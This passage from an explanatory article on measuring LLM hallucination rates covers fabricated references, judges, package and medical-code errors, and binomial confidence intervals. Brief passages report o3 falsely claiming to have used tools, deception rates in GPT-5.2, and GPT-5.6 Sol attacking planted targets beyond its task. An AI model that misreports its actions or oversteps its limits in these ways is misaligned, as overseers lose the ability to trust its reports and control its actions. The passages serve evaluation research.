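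To see which threshold was closer to the truth, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each band of scores. It judged all 75 of those scoring 80 or more to be real, along with 71 of the 75 scoring between 65 and 79, and 8 of the 75 below that. So the headline rates are much too high, because they treat the whole middle band as fabricated when nearly everything in it exists. If the three samples are typical, about 17% of all the references were fabricated. (The checker was itself a model, so that figure needs some caution as well.)

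Under this formula, a real reference can fail because its title is shortened. Naser's own paper has a long subtitle. If a model cited the paper by its main title alone, with the right author and year, and the database listed the full title, the two titles would share 7 words out of 22, giving a score of about 59. The program would class this correct reference as a fabrication, even at the lower threshold.

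Gaps in the databases could also produce false positives. At the higher threshold, the fabricated share was 26.6% for language processing and AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser thinks the models had seen more of the AI literature in training, which is plausible, but better database coverage alone would also lower a field's measured rate. Semantic Scholar, one of the three databases, was included partly for its extra coverage of computer science and biomedicine, the two fields with the lowest rates.

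None of these rates reflect everyday use. One set of prompts told the models to list at least eight papers, and another had them choose from a supplied list. In a control condition, no model cited anything, which Naser takes as evidence that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them. But the instructions in that condition told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result mainly shows that they complied.

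### Hallucinated claims that the judge passes

Suppose a judge is checking the false claim "Ada Lindqvist was born in 1902," which is about a botanist, and finds a page about an opera singer (also invented) with the same name and birth year. The judge can't tell from the claim that the page is about someone else, so it helps if the claim still includes the word "botanist" when the search begins.

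A judge can also find the right person but rely on a source that is wrong about them. According to the encyclopedia entry, Lindqvist ran the herbarium for twenty years, but the payroll shows sixteen. If a few other websites have copied the entry, a judge will find several sources that agree and may take that as strong support. The model may well have learned the mistake from the same pages. So when an error is common online, a model is more likely to learn it and a judge is more likely to miss it.

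Models can increase the number of such pages. Naser warns that when a made-up reference gets through peer review, later authors may copy it into their own papers. A search for the reference will then find it in print.

The test can also pass claims that are only partly right, such as "Lindqvist's 1940 field guide was the first to cover Arctic mosses". A hurried judge may confirm from a library catalogue that the guide came out in 1940 and stop there. Under VeriScore's rule, this claim would fail unless the evidence also showed that the guide was the first, but the judge still has to notice that "first" needs checking.

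Naser's scoring formula allows a similar mistake. A reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors gets 60 + 0 + 20 = 80 points, just enough to count as real. Such cases may be uncommon, since the check of 75 high-scoring references found no fakes. But a sample of 75 can easily miss a rare error.

### Text that fits the test badly

Some statements are hard to classify even with excellent evidence. "Lindqvist ran the herbarium longer than any of her predecessors" may follow from a list of directors and dates even if no document states it. A judge who looks for a matching sentence will call the statement undetermined, while one who calculates each director's tenure from the dates will call it supported.

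The judge has to allow some error in estimates. If Lindqvist's guide sold 38,700 copies, "about 40,000" is a fair description, but "exactly 40,000" isn't. A chatbot's guess that she collected roughly 10,000 specimens in her life may rest on reasonable assumptions about her working days. If there is no published total to compare it with, the judge would have to assess those assumptions.

A program that splits an answer into claims can drop the hedges. "She may have studied in Lund" becomes "She studied in Lund", and the judge then fails the chatbot for an assertion it didn't make. Keeping the hedge doesn't fully solve the problem, because almost nothing contradicts "may have", so a model that put those words in front of every invention would be very hard to catch.

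Some test sets use extra labels for awkward cases. Belikova and Rykov list several, including labels for partial support (FactCheckBench), sentences with no checkable facts (ANAH) and benign hallucinations (FaithBench). These labels make individual verdicts more informative, but someone still has to decide which of them count towards the hallucination rate.

Fiction is hard to judge because the user has asked the model to make things up. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 79 models the same 80 tasks, each of which allowed invention within stated limits. In one story task, a character named Priya must lead visitors out of a building. According to the fact sheet, she can tell left from right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had her feel the cracks and use them as a map. The model invented this use of the cracks, but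 relied only on details from the fact sheet.

In another story, Otto can identify coins by their weight and has to return a lost pouch. A model wrote that he recognised the coins as the ones used at a particular spice stall, and that the stallholder knew who owned the pouch. Nothing on the sheet supported either statement, and the model used them to resolve the whole plot.

Two people each rated 6,640 responses and judged that the prompt permitted about a fifth of the unsupported content, between 18.7% and 22.8% depending on its type. By their standard, if a test flagged every unsupported detail in these tasks, about one in five of its flags would be wrong. The proportion could be quite different in ordinary use, since most people who ask a chatbot for a drug dose don't want anything made up.

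A judge has to read the prompt to know what it permits, and this is also true in tests of other failures. For example, GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's test for hateful content. OpenAI investigated and found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow models to do.

To check a model's statements about its own actions, the judge needs the transcript, including a record of the tools the model used and what they returned. If a chatbot writes "I checked the herbarium's website", a web search can't show whether it did. Without the transcript, a judge might confirm every fact about the herbarium and never discover that the website failed to load.

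According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions it hadn't taken or finished tasks it hadn't finished. OpenAI tested o3 and gpt-5-thinking for this by disabling their browsing tools or making the tools return errors, and classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. When it removed the images from questions about charts, the figures were 87% and 9%. These tests are semi-natural, so the percentages apply only when a tool breaks or an image is missing.

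### How often judges and people agree

Researchers usually check an automated judge by having people label the same claims. OpenAI reports that the judge used for the GPT-5 factuality figures agreed with people 75% of the time on whether claims were factual. When staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had, so 75% agreement doesn't mean that the judge was wrong a quarter of the time.

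The agreement rate is still low for measuring something rare. The judge found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims. If the claims that people checked were typical, people disagreed with the judge more than five times as often as the judge found errors. If the sample contained extra flagged claims, disagreement in ordinary traffic would probably be lower. People checked only claims that the judge had extracted, so this comparison couldn't reveal errors in claims that the judge had skipped.

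A high percentage of agreement can be misleading too. Suppose two people check the 2,000 claims in the running example and each flags 20 as hallucinations, but they flag none of the same claims. They agree on 1,960 claims, or 98%, even though they disagree about every claim that either of them flagged.

Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

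κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each person flags 1% of claims at random, they will agree on 0.01² + 0.99² = 98.02% of them. The two people in the example agreed slightly less often than that, so their κ was about −0.01. If 10 of their 20 flags had matched, their raw agreement would have risen only to 99%, but κ would have been about 0.49.

In MUCH, Dentan and colleagues compared the automatic labels with those of two people on 200 answers and got κ values of 0.82 and 0.85. The two people's κ with each other was 0.92. These values are high, but the researchers had already discarded every answer in which GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 disagreed about even one claim, which removed about a quarter of the answers and 39% of the claims. On 100 answers drawn before this filtering, the two people's κ with each other was 0.80.

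Dropping ambiguous answers makes sense for a test set, which needs reliable labels. But someone measuring a hallucination rate has to classify the hard claims too, and the published judge–human figures for MUCH don't cover them. The discarded answers were also longer, averaging about 8.5 claims compared with 4.3 in the answers that were kept, so leaving them out changes the kind of answer the rate applies to.

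### Planted errors and natural ones

Checking whether a judge catches hallucinations requires many examples, and 2,000 ordinary claims may yield only 20. Planting errors provides more, but planted errors can carry traces of how someone made them. For example, a program might change Lindqvist's birth year from 1904 to 1940 while the correct year remains in the source document. A detector that compares dates will do very well on errors like that but may still miss an invented sales figure that the document doesn't mention.

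Belikova and Rykov base their caution about synthetic test sets on how researchers build them. They don't measure how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from planted errors to natural ones, but they note that detectors with more task-specific training often do better on familiar data but become less portable. A direct test would run the same detector on planted and natural errors, using the same kind of text and the same labelling rules.

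Some related evidence comes from errors that models made themselves. Naser trained a classifier to spot fabricated references from their wording alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the title. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fabricated reference a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would score 0.5. When the training and test references came from the same ten models, the AUC was 0.876. When the classifier trained on nine models and was tested on the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

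So a detector can lose accuracy when it is applied to another model, even if the prompts stay the same. It seems reasonable to expect a loss when the whole process that produced the errors changes, though these figures don't show how large it would be. The figures are also affected by the problem with the matching threshold, because the classifier learned from labels set at 80 points. If Naser's samples are typical, more than half of the references labelled as fabricated were real.

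## How often do models hallucinate in ordinary use?

OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, with web search on, made factual errors in roughly 1% to 5% of their claims when given prompts resembling everyday ChatGPT use. Of these answers, 5% to 9% contained a major error. On questions that researchers deliberately made hard, even the best systems with web search hallucinated in about 30% of claims.

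All of the rates for everyday prompts come from OpenAI, which has access to the conversations but also an interest in reporting low numbers. Outsiders can check some narrower kinds of claim. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) looked up the software packages that five models named in their code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) looked up the codes that three models assigned to clinical terms in hospital records. Rijo (2026) describes in *1 in 9 businesses OpenAI recommended carried a wrong claim, audit finds* how the firm Empirank checked a model's claims about businesses the model had recommended.

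OpenAI published the claim-level rate for GPT-5.2 in a chart. The value below is the one Lyubimova gave in a short news item.

| Model | Date and source | Prompts | Support test | Rate per claim | Rate per answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyday prompts* | | | | | | |
| gpt-5-thinking, search on | August 2025, OpenAI | Representative of ChatGPT use | Grading model with web access | 4.5% | 4.8% (major errors) | Not given |
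| o3, search on | August 2025, OpenAI | Same | Same | 12.7% | 22.0% (major errors) | Not given |
| gpt-5-main, search on | August 2025, OpenAI | Same | Same | 9.6% | 11.6% (major errors) | Not given |
| GPT-4o, search on | August 2025, OpenAI | Same | Same | 12.9% | 20.6% (major errors) | Not given |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | December 2025, Lyubimova | Representative of ChatGPT use | Grading model with web access | 0.8% | 5.8% (major errors) | – |
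| GPT-5.2 Thinking, maximum effort, search on | December 2025, OpenAI | ChatGPT queries without personal details | Grading models | – | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, maximum effort, search off | December 2025, OpenAI | Same | Same | – | 12.0% | – |
| *Tasks that researchers chose* | | | | | | |
| Five models | April 2026, Churilov | Programming questions | Live package registries | 3.6–5.0% of package names | 2.2–3.4% | Within 0.2 points either way, per answer |
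| Three models, no lookup | 2026, Born and colleagues | Hospital discharge summaries | Official list of codes | 10.9–19.3% of codes | – | – |
| An OpenAI model | August 2026, Empirank | Business recommendations | Verified business data | 1.9% | – | 1.3–2.8% |
| *Deliberately hard prompts* | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | February 2026, Fan and colleagues | HalluHard | Cited sources and web search | About 30% | – | – |
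| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | February 2026, Fan and colleagues | HalluHard | Same | About 60% | – | – |

The interval in the last column accounts for chance variation in which prompts or claims a study included. The two intervals shown are calculated from published counts and assume that each claim or answer is independent of the others.

### OpenAI's figures for everyday prompts

In August 2025 OpenAI had models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled, and used a grading model with web access to look for errors. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for its predecessor, o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for its predecessor, GPT-4o.

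The claim-level and answer-level rates from that test aren't directly comparable, because only the claim-level rate includes minor errors, such as a museum closing time that is off by ten minutes.

The distinction between major and minor errors appears to matter a lot. An average gpt-5-thinking answer contained about seven and a half claims, of which about 0.34 were wrong. If all the wrong claims had been major, they would all have been in the 4.8% of answers with a major error, at about seven per answer, so nearly every claim in those answers would have been false. It is far more likely that many of the errors were minor.

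The claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 0.8% in the December 2025 figures for GPT-5.2, but at least part of that drop probably came from a change in the test. OpenAI also retested GPT-5 Thinking. According to Lyubimova, its claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. An improvement to the model wouldn't move the two rates in opposite directions.

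The change may have been in how the grader split answers into claims, or in what it counted as an error. In August there were about seven wrong claims for every answer with a major error. If that had still been true in December, GPT-5 Thinking's answers would have averaged nearly 50 claims each. It is safer to compare models within the December test, where 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In the system card, OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's factual accuracy as on par with or slightly better than that of its predecessors.

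OpenAI was more enthusiastic in its launch post, reporting that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 and that 93.9% of GPT-5.2's answers with search were "without errors". That phrase probably means without *major* errors. The post gives GPT-5.1 an error rate of 8.8% with search and 12.7% without. The 8.8% matches the major-error rate that Lyubimova cites from the card, and the 12.7% matches the rate cited from the card in techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a copy of a Mashable article.

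Search roughly halves GPT-5.2's error rate on these prompts, from 12.0% of answers to 6.1% in the launch post. According to the card, the hallucination rate with search was below 1% in each of five areas, including law, tax and current news.

Empirank's audit also gives a low rate if only the claims it showed to be wrong are counted. Of 1,257 claims, 24 (1.9%) were wrong and 479 were undetermined, according to Sostav's *В рекомендациях OpenAI нашли недостоверную информацию о каждой девятой компании*, a Russian report on the audit. Counting the undetermined claims as hallucinated would raise the rate to 40%. The 24 errors concerned 20 of the 182 businesses (11%), and five businesses had an error that Empirank considered highly serious.

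### Invented package names

A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the attacker's code. Among the names the models suggested, Churilov found at least 23 that had previously hosted malware.

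Churilov gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. A program then extracted the name of each package that a user following the answers would install or import. A name counted as hallucinated only if two separate lookups both failed to find it, on two occasions at least twelve hours apart. A name still counted if someone registered the package after the model wrote the answer.

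Even this simple test is easy to get wrong. Earlier versions of the paper used outdated package lists and marked some correct code as wrong because the name it imports differs from the package's name. A version dated November 2026 fixed these problems, which lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

The last column of this table is calculated from the refusal rates and the rates per answer.

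| Model | Refused or gave no usable code | Invented, share of package names | Answers with an invented name | Same, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |

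GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per package name but the lowest per answer. It refused or gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't include a fake package. Leaving out the refusals moves its per-answer rate to the middle of the five models. The rate could still differ if it never refused, since the questions it refused may have been unusually hard or easy.

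The rate per answer is lower than the rate per name for all five models, which is the reverse of the usual pattern for answers with several claims. This is probably because many answers named no outside package. Refusals can't be the main reason, because DeepSeek V3.2 rarely refused.

The source of the questions made more difference than the choice of model. Roughly half were real questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. Together, the five models invented 2.3% and 3.1% of the package names they gave on the two sets of real questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% on the two synthetic sets. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate on both real sets (1.5% and 1.8%) but the highest or joint highest on both synthetic sets (5.4% and 6.3%). Someone choosing a model from the synthetic questions alone could easily have picked the wrong one for real programmers.

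Churilov took the questions from an experiment that Spracklen and colleagues ran on models from 2023 and 2024. In that study, an average of 5.2% of the package names given by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models and 3.59% for the best model. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the new study, now does about as well as the commercial ones, but none of the five models beats the best result from 2024.

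### Invented medical codes

SNOMED CT is a catalogue of clinical terms in which every diagnosis, symptom or procedure has its own numeric code. Born and colleagues gave three models a set of discharge summaries, the reports a hospital writes when a patient leaves, and asked for the codes. They counted a code as hallucinated if it wasn't in the March 2025 US edition, so their count included real codes that had been retired or existed only in the UK edition.

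When the models had to rely on memory, between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they wrote failed the test. Born and colleagues give a higher range in their introduction, 20% to 55%, but there they count each distinct code once, however often a model used it. Suppose a model writes 100 codes. Ninety are real but repeat the same 20 common codes, and the other ten are invented and all different. Then 10% of the codes it wrote are hallucinated, but a third of the distinct codes are (10 of 30).

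The real data had a similar shape. A model used a few invented codes often and many others only a few times each. A hospital that kept a list of known fakes would therefore keep finding new ones, and would do better to look up every code in the catalogue.

Born and colleagues also had the models choose a code for each term from a shortlist of five, which a program retrieved from the catalogue. The models almost stopped inventing codes. GPT-5.2 invented none, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented one each. But the codes were much less accurate. The share of GPT-5.2's codes that matched the reference labels was 16% with the shortlist, down from 72% when it wrote the codes from memory. It picked out the terms itself in both versions of the task.

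A test that only checks whether a code exists can miss most of the errors. In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 which phrases to code. About 14% of its codes didn't exist, 45% were correct, and the other 41% were real codes for the wrong thing. The accuracy figures are rough, because the researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and a commercial coding engine produced many of the reference labels, which they acknowledge favours their own system. The 14% figure doesn't depend on those labels.

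### Deliberately difficult prompts

People do ask models about package names and medical codes, as well as the legal questions and references covered in earlier sections, but the researchers chose the mix of questions. HalluHard is further from ordinary use because Fan and colleagues deliberately looked for obscure knowledge. For example, they based half of its research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking both hallucinated about 30% of the time.

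That is nearly 40 times the 0.8% reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking on everyday prompts. Harder questions explain only part of the gap, because HalluHard also tests whether claims are grounded rather than whether they are true. Fan and colleagues also found that the rate rose in later turns of a conversation as models built on their earlier mistakes.

Public test questions aren't always harder than everyday ones. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking hallucinated in 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims on three public sets of factual questions, well below its 4.5% on everyday prompts. Some of the gap may come from a difference in grading, because o3 listed the claims for the public sets and checked them in batches of ten.

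A model can improve in ordinary use while getting worse on a hard test, so the test alone can mislead about the direction of change. OpenAI monitors its models for deception, a category wider than hallucination that includes fabricated facts and citations as well as false reports about tools. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI reports deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's production traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But when OpenAI asked questions about charts whose images it had removed, with strict instructions such as to reply only with an integer, the rate was 89% for the newer model, up from 34%. OpenAI says the newer model gave priority to following the format.

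### What theory predicts

The paper behind OpenAI's post on hallucination, by Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors, gives a mathematical reason to expect some errors from a **base model**. A base model is the result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so they can't be worked out from other facts of the same kind. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in its training text. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appeared exactly once, we should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

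Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they indicate how many facts the model never saw. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear nowhere else in those statements. By the standard Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people who aren't in the first 1,000. A base model learns to write about things in roughly the same proportions as its training text, so about a fifth of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never seen. A guess at one of those birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

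The general proof treats the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The judge sees a mix that is half valid statements and half random errors, and it accepts a statement if the base model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

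Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the judge misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ is the difference between the probability that the model outputs a statement the judge accepts and the share of such statements in the training text.

If every statement is about an unseen birthday, the judge can do no better than chance, so err_iiv is ½. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364. The bound is then about 0.997 − δ. If δ is small, nearly every such statement will be wrong.

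The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, although Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real, imperfect text to make more errors. The bound is informative only when there are many wrong answers for each right one and δ is small. They argue that δ is small after pretraining, but later training can increase it. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. It puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in the training text, so its δ is close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero.

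So the result doesn't determine how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. Developers can train a model to abstain, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on about half of the SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues think developers do too little of this because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so models that guess score higher.

Search also weakens the link to training text, because a model can look up facts that it saw only once in training or never saw. On FActScore's requests for biographies, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong without browsing, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and 1.0% were wrong with browsing. Kalai and colleagues say their general analysis also covers systems with search, but the share of facts seen once describes only the training text.

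Born and colleagues compared how common each medical concept was with how often models invented a code for it. Models invented more codes for rarer concepts, but the effect was tiny (a correlation of −0.04). This is a weak test of the theory that models hallucinate more about rarer things, because the study measured how common the concepts were in 100,000 discharge summaries, not how often the codes appeared in training.

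The overall rate also depends on what people ask about. Suppose a model gets 20% of obscure birthdays wrong, and one claim in 200 in ordinary use is about an obscure birthday. Those errors would add 0.1 percentage points to its overall hallucination rate.

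## How large a sample does a small rate need?

A researcher who finds 20 hallucinated claims among 2,000 would probably find a different number in the next 2,000, even if the model had not changed. Statisticians call this chance variation **sampling error**. Mistakes by the judge are a separate problem, so we assume for now that there are none.

### The binomial model

Let *p* be the prevalence, *n* the number of claims the researcher checks, and *X* the number that turn out to be hallucinated. If the researcher draws the claims at random and independently, *X* follows the binomial distribution:

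P(*X* = *x*) = C(*n*, *x*) · *p*^*x* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

Here C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose which *x* of the *n* claims are the failures. The expected count is *np*. The count's standard deviation, which measures how far it typically is from *np*, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

If the true rate is 1% and the sample has 2,000 claims, the expected number of hallucinated claims is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. About 96% of such samples would contain between 12 and 29 hallucinated claims, and only 9% would contain exactly 20. A measured rate of 0.6% or 1.4% would not be unusual.

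The statistical model still holds when some claims are more likely to be hallucinated than others, because a claim drawn at random from the whole population has probability *p* of being hallucinated. The model also assumes that claims are independent, which is a stronger assumption and fails when several claims come from the same answer.

### Why the usual interval fails near zero

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it really does so is the method's **coverage**. The textbook method uses the measured rate *p̂* = *x*/*n*:

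*p̂* ± 1.96 · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. For 20 in 2,000, the interval is 0.56% to 1.44%.

A bell curve is symmetrical, but a count of rare failures can't fall below zero and has a longer tail on the high side. The formula also estimates the spread from *p̂* itself, so a sample that has unusually few failures gives a rate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow. With three failures or fewer, the lower end of the interval is negative. With none, both ends are zero, even though a sample without failures doesn't prove that the model never hallucinates.

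In *Position*, a paper on error bars for small tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use, where some models' intervals had zero width and others extended past the ends of the scale. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

A larger sample doesn't reliably fix this when the rate is small. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports that coverage for a true rate of 0.5% is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. Coverage drops because the interval for a sample with exactly one failure ends just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples contain exactly one failure, and with 592 observations their intervals no longer include the true rate. Coverage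 then recovers, but falls again to 85.2% at 954 observations.

### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

The **Wilson interval** still uses a bell curve, but calculates the spread from each candidate value of *p* instead of from *p̂*. It keeps every *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

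[*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z* · √(*x*(1 − *x*/*n*) + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

For 20 in 2,000, that is (21.9 ± 8.9)/2,004, or about 0.65% to 1.54%. The interval extends further above 1% than below it, which matches the longer tail.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end is the rate at which 20 or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance. Its coverage is never below 95%.

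The **Jeffreys interval** is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which rates are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a success to the sample. The updated distribution is a beta distribution over rates from 0 to 1, with parameters *x* + ½ and *n* − *x* + ½, and the interval is its middle 95%. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, adds one failure and one success instead.

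| Method | 20 in 2,000 | 2 in 200 | 0 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (normal) | 0.56% to 1.44% | −0.38% to 2.38% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 0% to 1.26% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.61% to 1.54% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0% to 1.22% |
| Jeffreys | 0.63% to 1.51% | 0.21% to 3.17% | 0% to 0.83% |
| Uniform prior | 0.65% to 1.54% | 0.31% to 3.55% | 0.01% to 1.22% |

Statisticians agree that the textbook interval is a bad choice here but disagree on the best replacement. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage can be far above 95%, making it wider than necessary. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds roughly two failures and two successes to the data and then applies the textbook formula. In a comment published with the paper, Agresti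 and Coull say they would use Wilson for practical work and keep their own interval for teaching.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Their simulations used at most 100 questions and mostly drew the true score from anywhere between 0 and 100%, so they give limited evidence about how well these intervals work when the rate is 1%.

The Wilson interval misses the true rate too often when that rate is extremely low. Suppose a sample has 2,000 claims and the true rate is just under 1 in 11,300. About 84% of samples contain no failures, and their intervals include the true rate. The other 16% contain at least one failure, and even one is enough to put the bottom of the interval just above the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. Brown and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the bottom of the interval for the smallest failure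 counts. The problem shrinks as failures accumulate. In large samples with at least ten expected failures, they put the Wilson interval's lowest coverage at 93.8%, compared with 90.5% for the textbook interval.

The choice between the better methods hardly matters with 20 failures, because their endpoints differ by at most 0.04 percentage points. It matters more with no failures, when the upper limit is 0.83% for the Jeffreys interval and 1.26% for the Wilson interval. Brown and colleagues consider that Jeffreys limit too low, and their modified Jeffreys interval replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson limit. A developer who has to show that a rate is below some threshold has a good reason to use Clopper–Pearson throughout, because guaranteed coverage is worth a slightly wider interval.

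### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a researcher checks *n* independent claims and finds no hallucinations. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the **rule of three**. No failures in 300 claims still allows a rate of about 1%, and no failures in 2,000 allows 0.15%. (The table's Clopper–Pearson limit for 0 in 300 is higher, at 1.22%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, which turns the 3 into about 3.7.)

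The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons to apply it when they read about complication rates of zero. They give the rule for samples above 30. A surgeon who has done an operation 50 times without a disaster can rule out only risks above roughly 6%.

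Using the upper bound as a best estimate overstates the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the rule's overstatement grows when someone combines several bounds. If a researcher finds no failures in 300 claims on each of ten equally common topics, averaging the ten upper bounds gives an overall bound of 1%, but pooling all 3,000 claims gives 0.1%.

The same paper warns about incoherent comparisons, such as comparing one model's upper bound with another's measured rate. If model A has no failures in 300 claims and model B has two, A's upper bound is 1% and B's measured rate is 0.67%. A careless reader might compare these two figures and prefer B, even though it failed more often.

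A Bayesian estimate avoids that mistake by treating both models the same way, but with zero failures it depends heavily on the prior. After 0 in 300, the average of the updated distribution is 0.33% with a uniform prior and 0.17% with the Jeffreys prior, although both priors are meant to add little information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore argues that analysts should use a prior based on what they already know. If earlier versions of a model had hallucination rates around 1%, a prior worth 2 failures in 200 claims would give an average of 0.4% (2 in 500).

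Bowyer and colleagues accept that an informative prior can narrow the interval, but they caution that reliable information for it is often missing and that an arbitrary choice can bias the result. This concern seems stronger when a company is measuring its own product. If the company uses an informative prior, it could at least report the result under a uniform prior as well.

A statistical bound also covers only the kind of case that the researcher sampled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of unauthorised attacks, in which OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding test infrastructure that a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that Astra's result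 doesn't establish that it would respect every boundary in the real world, since the test covered just two planted services in unusually difficult tasks.

Running the same test more times would lower the 3/*n* bound for those tasks, but wouldn't show how Astra behaves on others. Even within those tasks, a sample can easily miss a rare behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same challenges, and 55% of samples of 300 would contain no instance of a behaviour that rare.

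The card also shows that an observed zero can be unreliable. In simulated office work, Astra had a service-disruption rate of 0.0% without instructions about when to ask the user for approval, and 0.3% with them. The instructions are meant to reduce harmful actions, so the difference is more likely due to chance than to a real increase.

### How many failures a precise rate needs

A sample of 2,000 is large for a rate near 50%, because the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the rate. At a 1% rate, the margin is only 0.44 points, but that is 44% of the rate.

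Let *r* be the margin of error as a fraction of the true rate. Dividing the textbook margin by *p* gives

*r* = *z* · √((1 − *p*)/(*np*))

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = *z*²(1 − *p*)/(*r*²*p*)

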